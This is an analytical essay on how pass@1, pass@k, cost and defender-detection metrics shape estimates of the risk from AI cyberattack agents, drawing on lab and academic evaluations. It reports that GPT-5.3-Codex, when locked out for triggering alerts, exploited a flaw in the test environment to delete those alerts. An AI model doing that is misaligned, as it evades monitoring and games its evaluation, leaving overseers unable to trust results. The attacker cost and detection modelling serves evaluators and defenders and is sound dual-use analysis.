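| 5% | 100% | 84% | 34% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 100% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 90% | 100% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

If the defender never notices a failure, the attacker's chance of eventual success, P, is pass@k with unlimited attempts. If the defender notices every failure, P is pass@1. In between, the odds of eventual success are the odds of success on one attempt divided by d, the chance that the defender notices a failure. An agent that rarely succeeds on one attempt therefore has a better than even chance of eventual success only if d is smaller than its odds of success on one attempt.

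The expected cost per success doesn't change with d. At $1 an attempt and a 5% success rate, an attacker who moves on to a new target after each shutout still pays $20 in model costs per success. But if d is 10%, they also lose an average of 1.9 targets for each one they break into. If each shutout costs the attacker L, the full cost per success is

(a + (1 − p)dL) / p

where a is again the cost of an attempt. With L = $10,000, the $20 becomes about $19,000.

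L can be very large for skilled groups, often working for a state, that target a single system. Irregular notes that a failed attempt can have legal or political consequences for them, prompt the target to improve its defences, or permanently close off a route. These groups may care more about a high chance of success within a few attempts than about the cost.

The model assumes that defenders notice each failure independently, which real defenders may not do. A defender who ignores two failures and locks the attacker out after the third allows three attempts, so the attacker's chance is pass@3, or 14% at a 5% success rate per attempt. A defender may also notice a successful attempt and stop the attacker before the attacker benefits from it.

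### How often defenders notice

The value of d depends heavily on the target's monitoring. In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI ran several leading models against a test copy of its own research platform with the same defences. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One model succeeded for less than £150 in tokens. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. AISI doesn't give a detection rate, but the same agent would clearly have had many more chances against an organisation with only the basic system.

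A defender can also respond during the attack. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on simulated networks with and without AI agents defending them. The defending agents looked for intrusions, responded to them and tightened the machines' security while the attack was under way. In two scenarios, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacking agent captured every flag when nobody defended the network and none against the best defensive set-up. In a military scenario, the number of machines it took over fell from 16 to zero. The defence was less effective in a business network, where the attacker took over 45% fewer machines and needed three times as long.

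These results can't be converted into a value of d, because the defending agents also lowered p by making attacks less likely to work. They do show that a success rate measured on an undefended network can be far too high for a defended one.

A defender can also notice an attack and fail to stop it. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried a smaller model as the defender in the business network. It detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model, but it didn't replace the stolen passwords and it locked itself out of the system. The attacker gained control of 11 of the 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. In the formula, d should therefore be the probability that the defender both notices a failed attempt and ends the attack because of it.

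### OpenAI's case for pass@1

In its December 2025 safety document for GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI argued that an agent's consistency affects how dangerous it is. OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to carrying out attacks at scale. The company had studied past attacks that caused severe harm and concluded that all of them required finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently to do more damage or avoid discovery.

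OpenAI measured consistency by pass@1 on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges. Its experts considered the flaws relatively straightforward, so the test measured how reliably the model found them more than whether it could. Inconsistency makes attacks more expensive and easier to notice. OpenAI wrote that even occasional mistakes, if they form a consistent pattern, are incompatible with attacks at the scale it had in mind. It judged GPT-5.2-Codex too inconsistent for a High rating.

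The detection model supports the general argument, since at d = 10% an agent that succeeds half the time does far better than one that succeeds 5% of the time. It gives less support for distinguishing between two agents that both usually succeed. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% on CVE-Bench. In February 2026 its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 90%, and OpenAI treated it as High, partly because it had now passed the consistency threshold. At d = 10%, those scores give eventual success rates of 98.5% and 98.9%. The gap between the scores could also easily be chance, since with three attempts at each of 34 challenges it amounts to about three successes out of 102.

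The difference between 87% and 90% matters more in a long operation. If an attacker must complete ten such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, the chance of completing them all is 25% at the lower rate and 35% at the higher one. OpenAI also had other evidence of improvement, including better results in simulated networks, so the rating did not depend on CVE-Bench alone.

A more basic problem is that pass@1 doesn't measure stealth. An agent can succeed on its first attempt and still trigger many alerts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex in a scenario that temporarily locks out an agent if it triggers too many defences at once. In early attempts, the model gained the privileges it needed but caused so many alerts that it couldn't finish. It then used an oversight in the test environment to delete the alerts. Once OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model could no longer solve the scenario.

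Testers can measure stealth separately. *StealthBench* (2026) uses a panel of three language models to judge whether an agent's actions would have given it away, for example by leaking credentials or triggering a firewall alert. The judges agreed closely with one another across eight agent models and 14 scenarios (a kappa of 0.834, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the dataset is built on only 11 hand-checked incidents, and nobody has yet tested whether real security software would catch the same mistakes.

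Irregular's tests suggest that success and stealth have improved at very different rates. One group of challenges tests evasion, the ability to get past detection and other defences. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 49% of evasion attempts and GPT-5.3-Codex in 53%. In September 2026, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the much stronger GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 52%. Over the same period, the average success rate on a separate set of multi-stage attacks rose from zero to 59%. The test set-ups were not identical, so small differences mean little, but the rise in multi-stage success is probably not a sign of growing stealth.

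By then OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench, because models had become too good at it, and had rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the level above High. A model can qualify as Critical by developing working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An attacker can do that work offline, where an inconsistent model needs more attempts but its failures don't alert the target. This also weakens OpenAI's earlier argument, because a model could already qualify as High in a similar way, by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Consistency seems much less important for that work than for attacks on a live network.

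### Attackers who do not mind being noticed

The detection part of OpenAI's argument depends on detection harming the attacker. The groups Irregular describes attack many systems and don't need to breach any particular one, so being noticed may lose them only one target out of thousands.

Suppose such a group tries each of 1,000 targets once, with a 1% chance of success at each. If the outcomes are independent, it will break into ten on average, and usually between 4 and 17. It has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of breaking into none. The result is the same even if all of the 990 or so targets where it fails notice the attempt and block the group forever. Pass@1 is still the right starting figure because each target gets one attempt, but it has to be multiplied by the number of targets. OpenAI's point about cost still applies too, because a more consistent agent would need fewer attempts per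 break-in.

The calculation changes if all the targets have the same defence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that this defence has a weakness the agent can exploit. The average is still ten break-ins, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of 1,000. If the weakness is certainly there and the agent finds it in 1% of attempts, the shared defence helps the attacker. It takes 100 attempts on average to find a method that works, and the attacker can then use it on the roughly 900 remaining targets.

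Targets can also share warnings. Suppose one security company protects all 1,000 and blocks the attacker everywhere once it notices one failure. If it notices 10% of failures, an attacker who goes through the targets one by one averages 0.1 break-ins instead of ten. Even if it notices only one failure in 1,000, the average falls to about 6.3. Even an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed by any single target would then have good reason to want a consistent agent. OpenAI was referring to this kind of defence when it mentioned detection systems that look for attempts at scale. Attacking all the targets at once could defeat it, because the warning would come too late.

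OpenAI's argument is therefore strongest for a single well-guarded target, or for many targets that quickly warn each other. It is weakest for large numbers of unconnected, poorly monitored targets, where an agent with a 1% success rate could still do a lot of damage.

### 400 attacks on one honeypot

Few studies repeat the same attack often enough to measure consistency well. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four older models 100 times each against a honeypot, a deliberately vulnerable machine. The honeypot had three services, each with a well-known weakness, and a run counted as a full success if the agent exploited all three. Each run was limited to 25 steps.

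| Model | Full successes in 100 runs | Runs with at least one service exploited | Main reasons for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 92 | Gave up early (8), ran out of steps (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 69 | Failures of Anthropic's servers (39) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 100 | Ran out of steps (23), stopped too soon (21) |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 79 | Stopped too soon (52), gave up early (20) |

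Claude's 61% success rate reflects problems with Anthropic's servers more than the model's ability. The servers were overloaded during the test and rejected 91 of 1,135 requests. Erdem's software didn't retry the rejected requests, so 39 runs ended early. The other 61 runs were all full successes. The 61% is almost certainly too low as a measure of what Claude could do, because it counts each interrupted run as a failure. Erdem argues that the server failures don't bias the figure and compares it with the other models' rates. An attacker who depended on the same servers that night would have had the same problem.

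The other comparisons are not quite fair either. Erdem ran Claude at a temperature of 1.0 by mistake and the other models at 0.3. The qwen model, which ran on local hardware, had its full history available, while the others had little more than their last ten messages. Claude and qwen attacked one server, and Gemini and GPT-4o-mini attacked another with the same configuration. Erdem's software also prompted agents to move on when they got stuck, so an agent without those prompts might do worse.

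Despite these problems, the counts show how much the choice of metric depends on detection. By the usual formula, qwen's pass@10 for full success is 95% and Gemini's is practically 100%, so an attacker who could retry freely would have little reason to prefer either model. The honeypot never shut anyone out, but if a defender noticed half of all failures and shut the attacker out, qwen's chance would be 40% and Gemini's 92%.

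The ranking also depends on what the attacker needs. Gemini was the best model for exploiting all three services, while GPT-4o-mini was the best for exploiting any one of them, because it exploited at least one in every run.

An agent that succeeds consistently may also behave predictably, which could make it easier to detect. Erdem divided each run into phases and counted how many different sequences of phases each model produced. GPT-4o-mini produced 98 in 100 runs and Gemini only 48. Tools that look for known patterns of attack might therefore detect Gemini, the more successful of the two, more easily. Erdem didn't test this against real detection tools.

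The first successful exploit typically came about 15 to 30 seconds into a run, so a defender who needs several minutes to respond to an alert could be too late to stop such an attack. However, the honeypot was very easy to attack, and Erdem warns against applying that figure elsewhere.

### Operations with offline and live steps

Many operations require both pass@k and pass@1 to assess. An attacker might develop an exploit offline, with as many attempts as the budget allows, and then use it to enter a network where every later step has to work the first time.

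Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of producing a working exploit in one offline attempt, and the attacker can recognise a working one. With 100 attempts, the chance of getting a working exploit is 99.4%. The intrusion then takes ten live steps, and any failure ends the operation. If the agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The overall chance of success is also about 35%, and more offline attempts would barely raise it, because nearly all of the remaining risk is in the live steps.

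A single metric from an end-to-end test of the operation can be badly wrong here. The agent's pass@1 would be 1.7% and its pass@100 would be 83%. Pass@1 is too low because it allows the attacker only one try at the exploit, while pass@100 is too high because it allows 100 tries at the live intrusion.

Live steps are less demanding if the defender misses some failures and the agent can repeat the step. The detection model gives the chance of getting through each step, and raising that to the tenth power gives the chance of completing all ten:

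| Success rate per try at a step | Every failure noticed | Half noticed | 10% noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% | 39% |
| 90% | 35% | 58% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An agent with a 50% chance of success at each step does slightly better against weak monitoring than an agent with a 90% chance at each step does against a defender who notices everything.

Longer operations require even more consistency. The attack that AISI found on its own platform had five steps, and an agent with a 90% chance of success at each would complete it 59% of the time without retries. McFadyen and colleagues simulated a 32-step attack on a company network. With one try per step, an agent would need a success rate of about 98% at each step to have a 50% chance of finishing. They scored agents by how many of nine milestones they reached, with up to 100 million tokens per run, so a high score doesn't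 mean an agent is nearly that reliable at each step.

GPT-6 Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios at least once, but its average success rate across the ten was 59%. The first figure would matter more to an attacker who could restart a failed operation. An attacker with only one attempt at a randomly chosen scenario would succeed 59% of the time, and less often against a real target with better defences than the test.

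Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that failures are independent, which can make an operation look harder than it is. If the same weakness in the agent causes most of its failures, those failures will cluster in a few operations, and the rest will have few or none. In the extreme case, where all the failures fall in the same operations, an agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time would complete all ten in 90% of operations, rather than the 35% that multiplication gives.

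Attackers can also reduce the number of steps that the agent has to get right alone on a live target. If they know what software the target uses, they can build a copy and rehearse some of the steps offline, though the copy may differ from the real network in ways that matter. They can also have a person check the agent's actions before it takes them, as in one part of AISI's exercise, where a security researcher approved each action. Human review might prevent some serious mistakes, but it brings back labour that automation was supposed to save and makes it harder to attack many targets at once.

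## Do repeated identical attempts describe what a real attacker would do?

Pass@k describes an attacker who starts from scratch k times. An agent may learn during an attempt, but the next attempt begins with the same prompt, the same tools and no memory of the last one. A real attacker can read the record of a failed attempt, change the prompt, and continue from anything useful it produced.

Keeping partial results can greatly improve an attacker's chances. Suppose an attack requires finding a crash and then turning it into an exploit, and an agent has a 10% chance of completing each step it reaches in an attempt. An attacker who always starts over succeeds in 1% of attempts and needs 100 on average. An attacker who saves the first crash and starts every later attempt from it needs 19 on average. With 20 attempts, the first attacker has an 18% chance of success and the second has a 64% chance.

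### Improving an agent for less than $36

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker could improve an agent on a small budget. They list seven earlier evaluations of hacking agents. Most allowed repeated attempts, but none let the attacker improve the agent between tries.

The attacker in the paper's threat model has a language model, a harness, some computing power and a way to tell whether an attempt worked. The threat model excludes outside help, such as human hints or a stronger model, because such help would make it unclear how much of the danger came from the model itself. The budget is eight hours on an H100 data-centre chip, and those eight hours cost less than $36.

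Wei and colleagues spent this budget on 36 test tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. That is about a dollar per task. Their agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open model from 2024, and could take 20 turns per attempt. Its average pass@1 was 58%. They then tried five ways to do better:

| Method | What the attacker does | What Wei and colleagues found |
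|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Runs the same agent again, up to 33 times per task | Large gains, which shrink as k grows |
| Longer attempts | Lets the agent take more turns | No further gain in pass@1 beyond 40 turns |
| Prompt refinement | Adds advice to the prompt after each failure, up to 15 times per task | The largest gain |
| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successes at 54 practice tasks | Higher success on the test tasks, for 7.1 of the 8 hours |
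| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign its harness and tests each design on the practice tasks | Higher pass@1, but erratic progress at about 2 hours a round |

In prompt refinement, the same Qwen model reads the record of the failed attempt and its own earlier advice, then lists one thing to stop doing and up to three things to try. The next attempt's task description ends with this advice. Refined attempts solved more tasks than identical ones, even though the budget covers fewer than half as many of them.

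The biggest improvement was more than 40% over the baseline, which implies a success rate above 81%. Part of that gain comes from repetition alone, because the baseline was a single attempt. The comparison between refined and identical attempts is better evidence that learning from failures helps. Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k from repeated sampling does not capture an agent's full threat, because such a simple change can beat it.

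Adapting an agent can also make it worse at retrying. Wei and colleagues trained the model on just 33 successful attempts. Five passes through this data raised the model's success rate on the test tasks at every k they report. Ten passes raised pass@1 on the practice tasks further but lowered pass@k at larger k, because the model's attempts had become less varied. Ten passes might therefore suit an attacker with a single chance, but probably not one with many.

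The best method also depends on whether the target resets after a failure. Wei and colleagues call an environment non-stateful if the attacker can restore its starting state or has identical copies, as with a program on the attacker's own computer. A stateful environment keeps a trace of earlier actions, as when a login page locks an account after several wrong passwords.

In the stateful setting, the attacker gets only one attempt and can't retry or refine the prompt, so success is measured by pass@1. The attacker can still allow a longer attempt or improve the agent beforehand on practice tasks, but training and redesigning the agent used up most of the small budget. The gains were larger in the non-stateful setting. Many live targets fall between the two settings, because a defender may miss some failed attempts.

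The tasks were easy and the model is now old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current agents. Wei and colleagues also treat hacking tasks as having perfect verifiers. That is reasonable when the goal is to find a hidden flag, but an attacker who has only a plausible bug report may not know whether the attempt was a failure to learn from.

### Attempts that share notes

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Qwen3.8-27B, a newer open model, 12 hours each to work on 12 difficult tasks. Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of ten that shared a forum for posting and reading notes. The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average.

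Only one of the tasks involved hacking, an ExploitBench task that awarded up to 16 points for progress towards a browser exploit. A lone agent averaged 3.75 points and a team averaged 5.40. For the same 100 agents, the best team scored about 17% higher than the best lone agent, though both were probably far from a complete exploit.

Sharing also has a limit. Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and the best of ten teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher. They cite earlier research in which large groups settled on one solution and stopped exploring. An attacker may therefore do best with several separate groups of attempts, each learning from its own failures. Neither pass@1 nor pass@k for a lone agent measures how well that strategy works.

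### The same average, very different prospects

Pass@k can also mislead when it is calculated from a model's average pass@1. Two models could both have an average pass@1 of 20%, one because it always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never the rest, and the other because it has a 20% chance on each attempt at every task. With ten attempts per task, the first would still solve 20% of the tasks, while the second would solve about 89% (1 − 0.8^10) on average.

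An attacker with one attempt at a randomly chosen target does equally well with either model. If the attacker can retry without penalty, the second model is much more dangerous to any particular target. The first model is better for an attacker who can pick the targets and knows which ones it can handle, because it never fails on those. Real models fall between these extremes, and the spread of success rates across tasks determines how much retrying helps.

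### A few hard tasks shape the curve

Brown and colleagues, in their 2024 study of repeated sampling, found that average success on many sets of mathematics and programming problems follows a regular curve:

−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b are positive and depend on the model and the tasks. When pass@k is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of tasks still unsolved, so that share shrinks as a power of k. If b is 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many attempts.

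The average failure rate across tasks falls surprisingly slowly as the number of attempts, k, grows. For a single task with success rate p, the chance of k straight failures is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems behave this way and explained why the average doesn't. A task is very likely to be solved once k is much larger than 1/p, but if some tasks have extremely small success rates, there are always a few for which k is still too small.

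If tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the average share still unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% unsolved and 99 leave 1%. If every task instead had the average success rate of 50%, nine attempts would leave only about 0.2% unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the average failure rate follows a power law at large k only if the distribution of success rates has a particular shape near zero. The constant b depends on how many very hard tasks there are. When researchers repeatedly tried to get Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests, the average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that this happened because no request was hard enough to fail on every attempt.

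In one of Brown and colleagues' datasets, Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, made 10,000 attempts at each of 127 school mathematics problems. It succeeded in more than 20% of attempts at every problem except one, which it solved 13 times in 10,000. After 1,000 attempts per problem, that one problem accounts for practically all of the remaining chance of failure.

For an attacker with one target, the chance of success after repeated attempts depends on that target's own curve, which may be much steeper or flatter than the average. At a 20% success rate per attempt, a few dozen attempts will almost certainly produce a success, but at 0.13%, even 1,000 attempts leave a 27% chance of failure. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once the easy problems are solved, each new one often requires exponentially more computing, so performance levels off on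 any practical budget.

### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 16

Testers can rarely run 1,000 attempts at every task, so researchers have tried to predict pass@k from smaller samples. They usually plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it to larger k.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, identify problems with fitting a power law to pass@k at small k to predict it at larger k. The points on the plot come from the same attempts, so their errors are related. The power law may also appear only at large k, in which case the points at small k give the wrong slope, and some sets of tasks don't follow a power law at all.

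Kazdan and colleagues instead assume that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, which can take many shapes between 0 and 1. They fit it to the number of successes on each task and use it to calculate pass@k. They also make more attempts at the hardest tasks, because pass@1000 is almost the same whether an easy task's success rate is 25% or 75%. Their predictions were closer than those of earlier methods to the results of 10,000 real attempts per task.

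Even a good fit depends on the assumed shape. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that if testers make n attempts at each task and use only the overall distribution of success counts, the data determine pass@k up to k = n but generally not beyond. Testing more tasks doesn't remove this limit. Two models can have identical results at 16 attempts per task but very different success rates at 1,000.

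To see how large the uncertainty can be, Singh and Singh used Brown and colleagues' 10,000-attempt data to work out what a test with fewer attempts per task would have shown. They assumed that the test had no sampling error. Converted from failure rates to success rates, their results are:

| Model and problems | pass@16 | pass@1000 in the full data | Range of pass@1000 compatible with 16 attempts |
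|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, competition mathematics | 66.9% | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, competition mathematics | 80.7% | 96.9% | 92.5% to over 99.9% |
| Llama 3 70B, school mathematics | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, competitive programming | 15.8% | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% |

Singh and Singh emphasise failure rates, where the second row has by far the widest range, a factor of more than 2,600. The programming result matters more for judging an attacker's chances because its success rate could be anywhere from about a fifth to a half, even though its failure rate varies by a factor of only 1.5. With 64 attempts per task, all four ranges became very narrow.

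Using 64 attempts per task from the same data, the beta-distribution method predicted that about 0.001% of the school mathematics problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The real share was about 0.2%, because the smooth curve did not account for the single very hard problem. For the smaller model on competition mathematics, the method overestimated the unsolved share, predicting 8.7% when the real figure was 6.6%.

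OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests used 16 attempts per task, which is enough to estimate pass@12 directly. An estimate for an attacker with 1,000 attempts would depend heavily on assumptions about the hardest tasks. It would also assume that the attacker never learns from earlier attempts, because Kazdan and colleagues' method excludes attempts that use such feedback.

### Many short attempts or one long one

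With a fixed token budget, more attempts mean shorter ones. In AISI's illustration, the success rate is 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, so one long attempt uses as many tokens as 25 short ones. If every task is equally hard, the 25 short attempts are much better, with a 72% chance of at least one success. But if the model always solves one task in twenty at 2 million tokens and never solves the others, 25 short attempts still solve only 5% of the tasks, and one long attempt is far better.

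Some tasks are too long to finish in a short attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* gives the example of The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Twelve attempts of 2.5 million tokens use the same total, but each would run out of tokens long before the end, so pass@12 would be zero.

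AISI found that the minimum number of tokens needed to complete a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need, so a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the best recent models reached 80% reliability on hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, they reached it on tasks that take about 14 hours. An attempt at the higher limit cost only about $10 on average in AISI's earlier tests, so a tester who stops at 2.5 million tokens is assuming an attacker with very little money.

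When a task does fit into a short attempt, splitting the token budget can help. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter attempts that used the same total number of tokens. They didn't include hacking tasks, but the closest match is probably TerminalBench, a set of practical command-line tasks. With a total of 10 million tokens, one attempt solved 66% of those tasks and ten attempts solved 72%. The ten attempts took the lead only once the total reached somewhere between 5 and 10 million tokens. On academic questions that require no tools, they took the lead at about 219,000 tokens.

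The advantage of splitting was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks. On a set of 12 research-level mathematics problems, the three newest models did worse with ten attempts than with one. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a test that gives models many short attempts will understate a newer model's ability more than an older model's.

Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found a separate problem with very long attempts. In *When Agents Slow Down*, they let four coding agents use up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended programming and machine-learning tasks, and compared the agents' progress with what independent restarts would achieve. The comparison uses the fact that if n attempts compete against m others of the same kind, each is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are n to m that the best comes from the first group. A group with ten times as many attempts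 should therefore win at odds of ten to one.

Several agents initially improved faster than fresh attempts would have, because they built on their earlier work. Later, all of them improved more slowly than fresh attempts would have. On a shape-packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three sessions, choosing that number based on when the agent's progress had slowed. The best of the three would beat one long session about 82% of the time, and would beat the best of ten short sessions about 89% of the time.

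The strongest human contestants kept improving for days on a shared programming task and eventually overtook the agents. A skilled attacker who studies the agents' failures and redirects them may therefore get more from a large budget than either long sessions or independent restarts suggest. Liu and colleagues didn't test people directing agents in this way.

### When k stops being a meaningful unit

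Counting attempts makes sense when they all have the same limit, start from the same state and share nothing. Many current agents and tests don't meet all of these conditions. A team of ten agents that exchange notes could count as one attempt or ten. If an agent abandons its plan halfway through a session and starts again, a tester would record one attempt even though the agent has in effect made two.

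Feedback during an attempt makes the attempt count even harder to interpret. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers within one attempt. On the academic questions, the later submissions raised the success rate by 25 percentage points when the models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. A tester who allows only one submission per attempt would need a larger k to see any of that gain, and the resulting pass@k would still not include the benefit of learning from mistakes.

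*CT0* (2026), a paper on a cybersecurity model, argues that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. It also objects to plotting a best-of-k score on the same axis as a fixed-budget pass@1 score. For agents that learn or divide their own work, total tokens are a better basis for comparison than k. Readers also need to know how long each attempt could run and what information it could use from the others, since 50 million tokens can cover one long attempt, 25 independent attempts or a team of agents that share everything they find.

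## How much do published results change with the metric?

In September 2026 OpenAI published results for two of its models on SRE-Bench, in which an agent has to reverse engineer 262 programs, working out what they do without seeing their source code. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 55.9% and 68.7%. The gap in success rates barely changes, from 32 percentage points with one attempt to 30.5 with four. But the ratio of failure rates changes a lot. Sol fails 3.7 times as often as Astra with one attempt and about 40 times as often with four, when Sol has 82 programs left unsolved and Astra has two.

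If all the programs had been equally hard for Sol, four attempts would have raised its score from 55.9% to 96%. The score rose only to 68.7% because Sol nearly always fails on many of the programs, so an attacker using Sol gains much less from retrying than you would predict from its one-attempt score.

### Rankings that depend on the metric

Astra beats Sol on SRE-Bench with one attempt or four, but on other tests the order of the models changes. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, gave eleven agents four attempts at each of 250 defensive tasks. The agent has to find and repair flaws that the testers have planted in a real program. A patch passes if it blocks the testers' exploits and the program still works. Three of the agents compare like this, with the last column and the share of tasks solved every time calculated from the published figures:

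| Agent | pass@1 | pass@4 | All four succeed | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% | 79.2% | 52.8% | $1.85 | $2.76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% | 55.2% | $3.87 | $6.03 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% | 36.8% | $0.04 | $0.07 |

Opus leads on pass@1 and pass@4, Astra has the most tasks solved on every attempt, and DeepSeek is by far the cheapest. DeepSeek trails Astra on pass@1 but beats it on pass@4. Retrying helps DeepSeek more because it solved 92 tasks on some attempts but not others, compared with 44 for Astra. One Astra attempt costs as much as roughly 100 DeepSeek attempts, so a comparison at equal budgets would favour DeepSeek even more if the user could reliably identify a working patch.

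Checking whether an attempt worked is harder in defence than in attack. As Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out, a working exploit demonstrates its own success. A patch doesn't, so a defender without the testers' checks may succeed much less often than the pass@4 score suggests. The scores also count refusals as failures, so a model that often refuses can look less able than it is.

Dhakal and colleagues found a similar reversal on attack tasks when they compared purpose-built hacking systems with an ordinary coding agent using the same model. The purpose-built systems scored higher than the ordinary agent did in one run, but lower than it did over two. One such system, MAPTA, had solved 80 of the 104 XBOW web-hacking challenges with GPT-5. With the same model, OpenAI's Codex agent solved 70 in one run and 81 over two. Another system, PentestGPT V2, had scored 85.0% with GPT-5.2, while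 Codex averaged 79.8% per run and reached 88.5% over two.

Counting challenges solved in either run gives the plain agent twice as many attempts as the systems it is compared with. It also gives the agent a larger budget than MAPTA, since the two Codex runs cost about $55 and MAPTA's published run cost $21.38. Dhakal and colleagues base their main comparison on the single-run average, which seems fairer, and treat the two-run total as a measure of coverage.

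They made two runs of each of seven set-ups, including two other general coding agents, OpenCode and Pi, and two prompts with added security advice:

| Set-up | Solved in each run | Solved in either | Solved in both | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 and 70 | 81 | 59 | $0.40 |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed security prompt | 64 and 58 | 68 | 54 | $0.54 |
| Codex, GPT-5, whole-system security prompt | 60 and 68 | 75 | 53 | $0.50 |
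| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 and 54 | 67 | 44 | $0.21 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 and 46 | 65 | 39 | $0.23 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 and 82 | 92 | 74 | $0.61 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 and 96 | 99 | 93 | $0.72 |

With GPT-5, plain Codex leads on every count of challenges solved, but OpenCode's successes cost about half as much. Two OpenCode runs solve 67 challenges for $23.86, and one Codex run solves 70 for $27.71, so an attacker with about $28 would have little reason to prefer either. The ranking of the two security prompts depends on the metric. The whole-system prompt solved seven more challenges in at least one run, but the detailed prompt solved one more in both. The detailed prompt was four challenges ahead in the first run and ten behind in the second, so a tester who made only one run could have ranked either prompt first.

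The choice of metric mattered less as the models improved. The number of challenges that Codex solved in only one of two runs fell from 22 with GPT-5 to 18 with GPT-5.2 and 6 with GPT-5.5. Cost per success rose, partly because newer models cost more per token and partly because the testers raised the spending limit per challenge from 75 cents to $1.50 and then $5. Failed GPT-5.5 attempts cost $3.47 on average and successful ones 44 cents, so a lower limit would have saved money mostly on failures. GPT-5.5 solved 89 of the challenges within the original limit of 75 cents each.

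### A different count for almost every test

OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) use several metrics, and usually don't say why:

| Test | Attempts per task | Reported metric | Stated reason | Cost information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag, 2025 | 16 | pass@12 | None | None |
| CVE-Bench, 2025 | 3 | pass@1 | Consistency affects cost and detection | None |
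| Simulated networks, 2025 | 16 | Pass if any attempt succeeds | None | None |
| Irregular's challenges, 2025 | "Multiple" | Average success rate | None | Dollars per success |
| ExploitBench, 2026 | 5 | Credit pooled over all attempts | Follows the benchmark's own scoring | Results by reasoning effort |
| SRE-Bench, 2026 | 4 | pass@1 and pass@4 | None | Output tokens |
| Irregular's CyScenarioBench, 2026 | Not stated | Average success rate, and tasks solved at least once | None | Cost per success relative to GPT-5.6 Sol |

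OpenAI's description of pass@12 uses the unclear phrase "best set of rollouts", and its meaning could change the score substantially. A task solved once in 16 attempts scores 75% by the standard formula, but 100% if OpenAI chose the 12 most favourable attempts.

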